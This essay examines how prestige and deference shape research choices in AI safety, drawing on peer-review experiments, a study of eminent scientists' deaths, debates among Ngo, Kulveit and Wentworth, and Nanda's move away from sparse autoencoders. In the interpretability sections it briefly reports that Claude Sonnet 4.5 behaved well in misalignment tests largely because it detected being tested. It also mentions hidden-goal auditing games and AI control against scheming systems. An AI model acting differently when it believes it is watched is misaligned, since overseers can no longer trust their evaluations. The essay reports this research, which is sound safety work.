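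It is too early to score all these forecasts, but AI's rapid progress since 2022 favours the shorter ones. Respondents had deferred to Cotra at least twice as often as to Kokotajlo. This suggests that the most trusted person on a question like this needn't be the most accurate. It hardly shows that the community trusted the wrong people, because the evidence covers only one question and 91 volunteers, and a forecaster can be lucky once.

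### Names on papers

Outside AI safety, researchers have tested how a famous name affects the way work is judged. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a computer science conference into two groups and showed the authors' names to only one. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

Reviewers who saw authors' names favoured papers from well-known authors and institutions. Their odds of giving a positive score were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, meaning someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have had a 20% chance of a positive score, a famous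 author would raise that to about 29%, a top university to 28% and a top company to 34%.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of the names. Tomkins and colleagues compared papers of similar quality, as measured by the scores of the two reviewers who couldn't see the names, but such reviewers agreed with each other only modestly. If famous authors do write better papers on average, a middling score for one of their papers is more likely to be bad luck, and a second pair of reviewers would tend to score it higher even without knowing who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues also point out that reviewers could bid for the papers they wanted. Those who saw names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have reviewed the same paper for different reasons.

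In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of comparing different papers by sending out one paper under different authors' names. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and his former PhD student Sabiou Inoua wrote the paper. According to *Pandora's Box*, Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The researchers invited 3,300 people to review the paper, and 821 agreed.

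| Author shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| Nobody | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

Here the merit of the work can't explain the difference, because the work was the same. A reviewer could argue that a laureate is less likely to have made a mistake she can't see, but the editor wants to know what she found in the paper and may already know who wrote it. If the reviewer, the editor and later the readers all give extra credit for Smith's name, they count it three times. The comparison used only one paper, though, and few pairs of authors differ in fame as much as Smith and Inoua.

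Other studies have given less clear results. In an older experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, using false names and invented, obscure institutions. The editors and reviewers failed to recognise nine of them and rejected eight of those nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But some of the eight might have been rejected on resubmission even under their authors' real names. When a leading machine learning conference sent some papers to two committees, the results suggested that repeating the process would accept only 38 to 64% of the papers accepted the first time. Rebecca Blank's study of 1,498 economics papers found that hiding authors' identities made no significant difference for those at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they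 were.

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* made a broader comparison, using 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. It found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers saw authors' names, after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences choose their own rules, so those that hide names may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the experiments. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the author's name is usually visible from the start.

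### When a leading scientist dies

Prestige could accurately reflect a scientist's merit when it is earned and still do harm later. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They compared the small fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose eminent scientists had survived.

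In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, former collaborators published fewer articles in the star's field, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average. Many of these non-collaborators came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Outsiders apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, which is close to what Turner and Pope described in AI safety. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. The star's friends could prolong the effect, though. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered less where the star's main collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. In the working paper, they concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a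 bit too long".

These people had exceptional records of funding, citations, patents or prizes, so the study doesn't show that they were overrated. It suggests that even well-deserved standing can discourage good work by others. Citations are an imperfect measure of good work because they partly reflect fashion. The 8.6% increase is also fairly modest. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 academics in 2015, so many outsiders were available to move in. AI safety is far smaller, although there is a large pool of machine learning researchers in neighbouring areas.

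### The changing rank of theory

Research agendas also differ in prestige, and their ranking in AI safety has changed within a decade. When Turner was trying to catch up with the people he admired, he studied mathematics and physics and proved theorems. By October 2022 Habryka was worried about pressure towards machine learning instead. In a message he later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he described a shift towards requiring advanced knowledge of the field before people felt "allowed to contribute" to alignment.

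Habryka complained that his community was adopting machine learning's status hierarchy as well as its methods. He had no objection to learning machine learning, and could follow most conversations between its researchers. But the field's rewards seemed to him well suited to causing human extinction, so he didn't trust them as a guide to who might prevent it. He also admitted that he felt personally threatened by the shift, and felt that it threatened other people he liked and respected, which is a reason to treat his complaint with some caution.

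Theorists have faced the opposite complaint. Wentworth's postmortem of the field dismissed nearly all alignment research as worthless, with a few exceptions such as ILIAD, a conference for theoretical work. One of ILIAD's organisers, who believed that mathematical work was neglected and possibly crucial, objected that blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly and uninformed, and saw a growing sense of superiority among some rationalists. Another theorist warned colleagues against settling into the role of outsiders who talk about interesting things and never make progress, and said that if they thought they had a better approach, they should demonstrate it on something real.

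The discussion that followed shows why the two sides have trouble agreeing about merit. One participant had explained what they considered fatal obstacles to alignment to tens or hundreds of newcomers, and nearly all of them went on to do research that the same obstacles would defeat. The participant concluded that most people in the field didn't understand the obstacles, and answered "I don't believe you" when somebody said that researchers in the criticized areas understood the problem very well.

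If theorists treat choosing mainstream work as proof that a researcher doesn't understand the problem, success at that work can't improve the researcher's standing with them. The theorists' own standing is an imperfect sign of merit for a different reason. One critic complained that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum lacked machine learning's standards of rigour, so trends, personality and celebrity had too much influence on which research people praised. Machine learning's standards are easier to check because researchers can measure whether a method beats the alternatives on a task. Adopting them probably made the field better at telling who does competent experiments, but not much better at telling which experiments matter.

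The shift towards machine learning may have had good reasons anyway. Researchers now had capable models to experiment on, and companies were hiring people who could run such experiments. One participant in the ILIAD discussion accepted that the mainstream work was valuable but thought an extra researcher would do more good in theoretical work, because so few people were doing it. The distinction between an agenda's importance and the value of adding another researcher to it is useful for newcomers, who often assume that an important agenda needs them.

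### The craze for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the best case for checking whether an agenda's popularity followed its results. In 2025 the interviewer for 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Nanda told him that it tended to attract too large a share of the people available for AI safety work. Nanda thought more people should work on every area of AI safety, but that someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected one.

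Much of the excitement in 2024 was about one technique, the sparse autoencoder. While a language model processes a word, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers have evidence that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists, or roughly, to patterns of numbers that go up and down together. They don't know in advance which directions are meaningful. But most text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, so a direction for the bridge should matter only occasionally.

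A sparse autoencoder makes use of this. It is a separate network that learns, from a huge amount of text, to rebuild the model's lists of numbers from as few directions as possible at a time. Researchers then read the passages where each direction is strong and try to work out what it stands for. They hope to find concepts they wouldn't have thought to look for, whereas a probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect.

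Two groups, one at MATS and one at Anthropic, published promising results at about the same time. Anthropic later released a version of its model Claude in which it had turned up the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked for a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs, the model included the bridge among the ingredients. Nanda loved the demonstration, but noted that few people asked whether a simple written instruction could have produced the same effect. (He thought it probably couldn't, quite.)

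Nanda's own team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. To help other researchers, it released a free set for one of Google's models, which took about as much computing as training GPT-3. At first the team judged its progress by how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild the model's activity. A team could improve that kind of score for months without finding out whether the technique was useful. In a late 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

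The team then tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. Users sometimes disguise such requests with "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The team expected sparse autoencoders to work well even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because the directions were supposed to match real concepts. But simple probes did far better. In March 2025 the team published its negative results and said it would give the technique a lower priority.

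Part of the trouble is that an autoencoder can use few directions at a time without finding sensible concepts. In an example Nanda gave to 80,000 Hours, a model might have one direction for words that start with E and another for "elephant". Both apply to the word "elephant", but an autoencoder can use one direction instead of two by letting "elephant" imply the E. It then learns a strange direction for words that start with E, except "elephant" and perhaps several others. Later designs reduced this problem, but Nanda thought the technique was messier than he had realised when he first got excited about it.

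Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. At Anthropic, Sam Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it. Most teams succeeded. The winning team used a sparse autoencoder, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Sparse autoencoders also did well at suggesting why people click on some headlines more than others. The evidence therefore supported giving them a smaller role rather than abandoning them.

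By late 2025, Nanda's team had changed its approach to start with a safety goal and look for a related task that it could test on today's models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether they have found anything true and useful. Nanda's favourite example of this approach came from Anthropic, where researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in misalignment tests largely because it detected that it was being tested. Subtracting one simple pattern from the model's activity seemed to stop it detecting this, so the researchers could go back to testing how it behaved. Nanda said in a talk that the ambitious work on understanding whole models had been useless for this.

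### Following the results or following Nanda

A prominent researcher's change of mind allows a test similar to the one Azoulay and colleagues based on scientists' deaths. If other people had taken up sparse autoencoders because of the evidence, they should have changed direction when the evidence changed, but if they were following leading researchers, they should have waited for one of them to move. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the field had "corrected a fair bit" by 2025. He had written the March post slightly provocatively to encourage this, so he evidently expected his opinion to influence others.

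The dates alone don't show which it was, because Nanda's team published its results and its change of priorities together. It would be more informative to know which projects people dropped. Suppose 40 projects used sparse autoencoders before the post, half to detect something the researchers had already specified and half to look for something unknown, and the total then fell to 24.

| Type of project | Before | After, if people follow the results | After, if people follow the leader |
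|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Looking for something unknown | 20 | 20 | 12 |

The numbers are invented, but one would look for the same difference between the last two columns in real data. People who followed the results would mostly leave the kind of project where probes had done better. People who only heard that Nanda had given up on the technique would leave both kinds about equally. He says many people wrongly took him to think that sparse autoencoders were terrible or didn't work. If they acted on that, they were relying on a claim that he hadn't made and the evidence didn't support.

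Nobody seems to have published the counts needed to answer this. Paper counts would show a change late, because many papers that appeared in mid-2025 came from projects that began before the post. Applications to MATS might be a better measure. Applicants choose which mentors to apply to, and many mentors run their own selection process, so the programme could compare what applicants proposed to work on before and after March 2025. It could also check whether interest had already shifted when less famous groups published disappointing test results.

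Asking people for their reasons wouldn't be enough. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) warned that people who hear a forecast with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them when they were really deferring to the speaker. Clarke replied that he had done this "loads" himself. Similarly, someone who dropped sparse autoencoders in April 2025 could sincerely cite the jailbreak experiment without having asked how well it was done or whether it applied to their own project.

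Following Nanda was reasonable on questions such as whether probes beat sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests. He has had years of feedback on such questions, and few people had the resources to repeat his team's work. There was less reason to follow him on whether the whole field should give up trying to understand models completely. That is a question of strategy, and that same March he had told people not to trust him too much on strategy. He repeated the warning to 80,000 Hours, saying he hoped to find some of his current beliefs false within a year or two, because otherwise he was probably deluding himself. Some colleagues still thought that trying to understand models completely would succeed, or that it was the best way to discover useful tools. He considered the second view fairly reasonable.

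The dispute over interpretability's value also extends beyond one technique. A critic in the ILIAD discussion compared studying a mind through its low-level components to learning arithmetic by examining a calculator's transistors. The 80,000 Hours interviewer similarly objected that nobody would explain the Second World War with particle physics. Nanda answered that people could have dismissed cell biology in the same way, because cells are tiny and bodies are large, yet many cancer treatments depend on it. He admitted that anyone can produce an analogy for the position they already hold. The ambitious approach still has supporters in late 2026, a year after his team changed direction, so it is too early to conclude that the field has rejected it.

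### Why interpretability might be popular anyway

People may have chosen interpretability mainly for reasons other than prestige. Nanda thinks the subject is fascinating because AI systems are reshaping the world and nobody understands how they work. It also suits people who like quick feedback, as he does. He told 80,000 Hours that he would probably be much less effective in another area, even ignoring what he has already learned.

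Interpretability research is also cheap to start. A beginner can work through good free tutorials, then try to reproduce a paper's results using free online computing. Newer areas, such as AI control (ways of using an AI system safely even if it may be working against its developers), had fewer teaching materials in 2025. A student who began with interpretability may have chosen it because she could learn it by herself, regardless of its reputation.

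Money and jobs also draw people to interpretability, as prestige does. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 before it had a product, which baffled Nanda. Investors and employers may be backing the agenda because they think it works, because it could make money, or because famous people work on it. Newcomers who follow the jobs will be influenced by all three motives, even if they don't admire anyone who works on the agenda.

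These explanations are hard to separate from prestige because prestige helps create the conditions they describe. Nanda has supervised about 50 junior researchers and says one of his hobbies is promoting research well. He thinks most AI safety researchers are bad at it, and that AI control could attract more people if somebody presented it as a battle of wits against an AI that may be scheming. A popular researcher attracts students, and some of them write tutorials and become mentors, which makes the subject easier to enter even for people who have never heard of the researcher.

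One way to separate the effects of reputation and difficulty of entry would be to improve the tutorials for a less fashionable agenda while its leaders, funding and results stayed much the same. If applications rose sharply, difficulty of entry had been keeping people away. If they hardly changed, reputation or the appeal of the subject would be a better explanation. Programmes could try this fairly cheaply, for instance by writing a good course on scalable oversight, which Nanda thought got too little attention.

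Even if prestige drew too many people into interpretability, the harm may be smaller than it looks. Nanda says that many of them, possibly including himself, wouldn't otherwise be working on AI safety at all. Their choice took nothing from scalable oversight, except perhaps some of the field's money and mentors' time. The loss is clearer when someone would have been equally good at either and picked the one everybody at a talk was excited about. One of Nanda's former MATS scholars, Cody Rushing, moved to AI control at Redwood Research, and Nanda thought the move was great.

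## Should people resist the pressure, or should the rewards change?

Researchers who agree that prestige and belonging distort what people choose to work on still disagree about who should act on it. A newcomer could train herself to resist the pressure, or the people who hand out jobs, grants and attention could reduce the penalty for honest doubt. Ngo, Kulveit and Wentworth argued about this in August 2026, in the comments on the instalment of *What just happened?* in which Ngo described his own flinching.

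### What Ngo asks of people

Ngo proposes three standards. The first is to assume you are choosing for many other people too, because others will copy your decision or make the same one for similar reasons. The second is to state the claims your decision depends on, which people in the field call cruxes, and to say publicly when one fails or you replace it. He wants individuals to do this because no one person is accountable for a group's statement. The third is to have enough integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power.

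His examples of the third standard are mostly outsiders. MIRI stopped publishing its research by default because the work might help others build more capable AI. Janus, an independent researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in steps before it answers) more than a year before it became mainstream, and Ngo understands that she kept fairly quiet about it. He contrasted her with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom he accused of being unwilling to hold back even one important paper. Ngo retracted that accusation in the post itself after seeing further evidence, which is the kind of thing his second standard asks for.

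A crux is only useful if a researcher can find out that it is false in time to change plans. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that a more detailed version of Ngo's argument could change their career, and outlined what their own plan required, including that no generation of AI systems successfully takes over. Ngo objected that nobody has a solid measure of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan would seem to be working until it failed. He suggested asking whether AI systems are gaining more power for themselves than people gain by using them, though he admitted this is hard to define. Mira could make the same mistake by saying she would give up on interpretability if it failed to prevent a catastrophe.

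### Credit for steps not taken

Kulveit agreed with much of the diagnosis but thought Ngo underestimated how hard his advice is to follow. Nobody gets credit for steps they didn't take, as Kulveit's own group had found when it kept quiet about ways to make models more capable. (Its funding has improved since the start of 2026, but he doesn't think this changes the argument.)

Kulveit also pointed out that the people the field praises for integrity tend to have sought power first. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left on principle, and could then warn the public with the authority of a former insider. Someone with more foresight might never have joined, and Kulveit thinks such a person would have trouble getting noticed. Ngo gave a real example that counts against his own position. He thought Ben Hoffman, an early critic of OpenAI, had been roughly that person, and that the wider community hadn't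 paid Hoffman much attention.

Ngo conceded that he was recommending sacrifice while having money and prestige from OpenAI, and that readers should be more sceptical of him and his advice for that reason. When he imagined advising his younger self, he found it hard to see what would have worked without close exposure to the failures of prestigious institutions, "plus a bunch of money".

Kulveit's most serious objection is that beliefs drift towards whatever is rewarded. He adds that intelligence doesn't protect people, because clever people just produce better justifications. If he is right, researchers won't catch the problem just by stating their cruxes, because those whose beliefs have drifted will sincerely choose cruxes that their current jobs satisfy.

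Ngo's experience with a job offer in 2026 supports this. Resolution, a research organisation, offered him a post in agent foundations, then withdrew it out of concern that his public political statements would put off other recruits. Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he had made a significant mistake by accepting without thinking much harder about how joining might do harm. He often writes about how incentives skew people's thinking, and he still failed to allow for it. He also thought decisions like Resolution's make it riskier for younger and less wealthy researchers to speak freely. The dispute was about politics rather than research, and some readers thought Resolution was right to worry, but a fellow with no savings could conclude that criticising an agenda is risky too.

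### The alarm and its costs

Wentworth agreed that Kulveit had described most people accurately. His own defence is a mental habit in which something in his head screams "IT'S A TRAP!" whenever he notices the pull of mainstream status. He thinks the pull is a bad guide even for someone who wants status, because it mostly rewards conformity and the power on offer is like that of a person walking at the front of a parade. He thinks the habit can be taught in principle, but people seem to have to learn the hard way why they need it.

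Kulveit thinks this kind of resistance isn't healthy for most people in the long run. People who let the fear of catastrophe overrule all their other motives usually do so through what he calls an internal dictatorship, which he compares to avoiding sex for fear of hell. He considers this a poor state of mind for conceptual research. He doesn't explain why, but the claim is plausible, because such research involves playing with ideas that mostly come to nothing, and someone who judges every afternoon by whether it helps prevent human extinction may not let herself do that. Trying to settle everything before graduating nearly drove Nanda out of the field.

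Several people in the thread disagreed. One thought that deceiving oneself about one's reasons was surely the unhealthier option. Another, who had quit a job to help lead a German campaign for pausing AI and had hardly any money, said it no longer felt like a sacrifice, but guessed that most people would need at least four years to reach that point. Ngo recommends meditation-like practices, body work and similar things. He says people who do them tend to remain able to change their minds, but this is his impression of people he knows, and people who are already flexible may be more willing to try them.

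Kulveit guesses that he knows tens of people who can weigh the danger sensibly against their other motives. Ngo is content with numbers like that, because he cares more about improving the best people than raising the average. He thinks a small group that gives credit for restraint will achieve more than a large one that doesn't, much as the early rationalists quickly gained influence. This may be a good way to found a new school of research, but it does less to prevent copying, because newcomers could adopt the new school's agenda for the same reasons they adopted the old one's.

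### From joining a company to choosing an agenda

The three men were mainly arguing about whether to work for companies that build advanced AI. Wentworth's alarm suits that question because he is sure which choice does harm. An agenda's popularity is much weaker evidence of harm. If popular agendas are even slightly more likely to be good than unpopular ones, someone who always avoids them will do worse than someone who chooses at random. Wentworth also describes a pull towards *mainstream* status. A newcomer whose friends all read LessWrong may feel a stronger pull towards whatever is admired there, which an alarm tuned to big salaries and famous companies would miss.

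Ngo's first standard applies better here. In Nanda's example of the ten researchers, a newcomer who imagines choosing for everyone has a reason not to join the crowd around the most admired one. Ngo says the standard would steer people away from research that does harm if too many pursue it.

One commenter said that many junior people "kinda wasted their time" by taking up Redwood Research's work on AI control without understanding Redwood's reasons for doing it, which depended on its own situation. The commenter partly blamed small grants and training programmes for pushing these people to start building things on the third day, and thought they might have done better to spend six weeks reading Redwood's posts and writing down their thoughts, then two weeks proposing experiments for AI companies to run.

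The commenter guessed that mentors would welcome such a plan and that junior people don't realise it. If so, programmes could solve part of the problem by telling them. But a fellow who spent eight weeks of a twelve-week programme this way would have four left for her own experiments, and a future employer will find it easier to judge a finished paper than a bad project she avoided. Kulveit's point about credit applies to her as well as to people who turn down OpenAI.

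### Repeating an argument back

Some proposals ask newcomers for much less than courage. Nanda's main method for understanding other researchers is to ask how, concretely, their work reduces the risk, repeat the answer in his own words, and ask what he got wrong. He finds that people correct a summary more easily than they explain from scratch, and that saying something confused aloud is awkward, which makes it harder to skip the confusing part, as Turner did. Nanda also suggests sending the researcher a written summary afterwards.

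The closest experimental evidence comes from pairs of people making numerical estimates. In one study in *Two to tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011), people who asked about the basis of their partner's estimate gained more accuracy than people who explained their own, but they also yielded more to their partner. This helps when the partner knows something useful, but a fellow who questions a mentor this way might just agree with him more, including where he is wrong.

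If Mira learns to restate her mentor's view smoothly in his favourite terms, he will probably take it as a compliment and think well of her. She will get more out of the exercise if she uses her own words and adds a consequence he hasn't mentioned, such as "so you'd expect probes to beat plain questioning on a model trained to hide something?" He might disagree, which would teach one of them something.

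Labelling borrowed beliefs addresses a different problem, which is that listeners count one opinion several times. Nanda, who tries to label his own, also wants people to decide whom to defer to subject by subject. He would trust a Cambridge mathematician about a theorem, but not about the best way to teach mathematics. Nobody seems to have measured whether labels make a group's opinions more accurate. Labels can only help if people know which beliefs they borrowed, and Clarke admits he had often thought he was persuaded when he was deferring, which suggests that many labels would be wrong.

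Saying whom you defer to can easily become name-dropping. Someone who says "I mostly defer to Paul on this" mainly shows that she knows Paul's work. It is less impressive but much more useful to say "I haven't checked whether the lie always leaves a trace, and I'm taking my mentor's word for it", because the listener then knows which step might be wrong.

### Permission to disagree

Nanda tells newcomers that they have permission to disagree even with very cool, high-status people, because being clever only means being right more often. There is decent evidence that groups benefit from such disagreement. *Expert Status and Performance* describes workshops in which experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them. The group's average after the discussion was usually at least as accurate as the estimate of its best-regarded member, who often did poorly by comparison. In one workshop,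 several of the most experienced people improved a lot after hearing the others, so eminent researchers may benefit more than anyone from being contradicted.

Permission to question an agenda may not be enough if people who do so still look hostile. In *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, Galindo-Silva (2026) models a group whose members can't tell a diligent question from an oppositional one. Suppose four people at a hub will always ask "why would this work?" to cause trouble. If four others ask it sincerely, there is a 50% chance that any given questioner is a troublemaker. If 36 others ask it sincerely, the chance falls to 10%. A sincere questioner is therefore less likely to look hostile when many others ask too, so the same wish for approval can keep people silent where questions are rare and keep them asking where questions are common.

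This suggests that courage and rewards are more connected than the argument between Ngo and Kulveit makes them look. The first few people who ask risk the most, and each of them makes it safer for the next. It makes sense for mentors and well-known researchers to go first, because they can best bear that risk.

The model also implies that protecting dissenters won't solve the whole problem quickly. Independent judgement takes effort to maintain, and people let it lapse when questions only get them into trouble. Protection lets those who still have it act on it straight away, but the others can't regain it immediately, because members reconsider their habits only from time to time. If the dissenters aren't competent enough, protecting them can even do harm at first. However, Galindo-Silva has in mind people who depart from an established routine, whereas a fellow's mistaken question at a seminar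 takes up only a few minutes. A training programme might also change faster than an office, since it gets a new cohort every few months. The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to a research community.

Formal encouragement has had mixed results on LessWrong. One frequent critic reports that people who sharply criticise certain well-known writers usually learn something and gain standing. Another user offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their view on a technical question, but nobody took up the offer. Perhaps readers agreed with the user, or didn't think changing a little-known person's mind was worth their time, even for $1,000. Where criticism does earn standing, some people will criticise for that reason, adding another level to the hierarchy of clever opinions that Alexander described.

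Leaders can also ask people not to trust them too much. The little evidence on whether this works is discouraging. Nanda agreed that his warning about strategy might not stop junior researchers from deferring to him. A newcomer who hears a general disclaimer learns that the speaker is modest, but not what to doubt. A mentor would probably do better to name one claim he is unsure of and the result that would change his mind, or to wait to give his opinion until the fellows have given theirs.

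### Comparing proposals without names

The participant in the 2023 LessWrong thread who described how one idea of good research could take over the field also suggested holding more competitions as a remedy. Judges would compare two anonymised alignment proposals and decide which had the better answer to each possible safety problem. If the winners gained status, people would learn to concentrate on merit.

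Research on peer review gives some support for hiding names. Reviewers at a computer science conference rated papers more favorably when they could see that the authors were famous. But in such a small field, judges can often guess the author from the vocabulary, and they can always see which agenda a proposal belongs to. Hiding names also hides track records, which are useful evidence on some questions. And "the better story" is still a matter of opinion, so judges who all learned alignment from the same people could treat unknown authors fairly and still prefer the usual ideas.

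Ngo thinks that LessWrong already rewards good writing whoever it comes from, and cites an established writer who experimented with posting there under the pseudonym "Conor Moreton". This offers some reassurance to unknown people who already write that well, but most beginners don't.

Competitions also favour people with time to spare. Someone who looked through 16 awards from an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, couldn't find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. The same person hadn't entered because a winning entry would have taken about a month. A contest that asked for short entries and paid people for the time to write them would be fairer to newcomers. It would also make some of them well known, which is partly the aim, but their next proposals would need to be anonymous too.

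### Writing first and talking afterwards

The best-supported practice, writing down your own answer before hearing the group's, is also one of the easiest. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reported a line-judging experiment in which the benefit of writing an answer first depended on what participants wrote it on. The table shows how many times out of 24, on average, participants followed the group in an error.

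| What participants wrote first | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| An answer on a pad, which they wiped each time | not tested | 3.90 |
| An answer on an unsigned sheet, which they later threw away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| An answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

The pad helped, but less than half as much as the sheets. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people with unsigned sheets still felt others might see what they had written, whereas people with the pad had only themselves to answer to. So a good part of the protection seems to have come from not wanting to look inconsistent, which is the same sort of concern that makes people follow a group.

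Another condition in the experiment should worry anyone who runs a close-knit cohort. Some participants behind partitions learned that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They wrote nothing down, and they followed the others' mistakes 12.47 times on average, about twice as often as people with no team. Nearly half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the group, even though going along with its errors made it less likely to win.

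People can still benefit from discussion, especially if they make their own estimates first. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, found that discussion is good at removing very large errors if both people have already made their own estimates. If they haven't, it reduces accuracy because they consider too narrow a range of answers. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, reported by Medical Xpress (2012), 252 people estimated facts about the United States, either alone or in pairs that hadn't first written separate estimates. The pairs were more confident than individuals and made less use of other people's answers, which removed any advantage of working together. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), people in a large crowd first gave their own estimates and then debated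 in small groups. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the original estimates.

Writing down an answer before discussing it can make people reluctant to change it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested a procedure in which experts on natural resources give private estimates, discuss them without having to agree, and then revise. Participants showed little sign of groupthink, but they tended to keep their first answers, changing only about three of their 13 best estimates. Their accuracy improved on two-thirds of the questions where they changed a best estimate, so they should probably have changed more.

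These experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody can yet check whether an opinion about the future importance of interpretability is right. The practice might still stop eight people in a reading group from mistaking each other's silence for understanding. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* recommends that biosafety reviewers think in private and then each share their first thoughts in full before any discussion, partly to make it harder for high-status members to dominate. A reading group could do this in ten minutes by having each person write down one number and two sentences of reasons. Leaving the notes unsigned avoids most of the trouble with signed ones, which some people will write to impress and may then defend for the rest of the evening.

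### Giving prestige to better things

The participant who proposed anonymous competitions thought people do the work essentially because useful progress earns them prestige, and that the trouble starts when prestige stops matching reality. A LessWrong post with a similar outlook, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, observes that people will spend decades in careers their ancestors couldn't have imagined to gain prestige by the standards of their local culture. If people are that adaptable, a field that changed what it admires could expect many of them to follow, even if they still wanted prestige.

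Kulveit takes a similar view, guessing that the aim should be to align the rewards rather than rely on self-sacrifice. But what he and Ngo would like to reward is hard to see. As a commenter in their thread pointed out, anyone can claim not to have done something. One suggestion was for researchers who hold back a dangerous idea to publish a coded fingerprint of it, then reveal the text once others have had the same idea, to prove that they had it first. Another reader had considered this and decided that writing up a convincing version took too much work for an idea one doesn't mean to use. A third thought that having an idea is only a small part of making an advance, so the proof would earn less credit than people hoped. It may be easier to take credit away from people who do visible harm than to find everyone who refrained.

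Choosing an agenda is more promising in this respect, because much of the behaviour worth rewarding leaves a record. A hiring panel can ask an applicant for a prediction that could have failed, a negative result she published, or a project she dropped and why. Predictions are the hardest of these to fake, since she doesn't control the outcome. Public changes of mind are easier to fake, because if retractions became fashionable, people would retract claims they had never much believed.

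Rewarding solutions with prestige gives researchers a lot to lose by admitting that theirs don't work. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai worries about movements that form around problems which may not be solvable in the time available. People already tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, and members' identities, incomes and status would come to depend on having a good approach. Researchers would have less to lose if the field also gave real standing to anyone who shows that an approach fails, including its inventor.

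One LessWrong writer accepts that social motives are unavoidable but doubts that they must all feed into a single ranking of status. A newcomer who could earn respect for reproducing results, finding errors or explaining other people's work clearly would have less reason to adopt a famous agenda just to gain status. Prize money alone may not create that respect, since a review by the research group Rethink Priorities found only a weak correlation between large cash prizes and prestige.

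The commenter who criticised the copying of AI control imagined removing much of this competition by merging most safety organisations into one, whose boss would decide who worked on what. Junior people could stop guessing what the highest-status researcher wanted, because somebody would tell them. The commenter wasn't sure this would be better. It would be dangerous in a field that can't yet tell which agendas work, because a newcomer who distrusts one prominent person's judgement can now apply to another, and a merger would make that harder.
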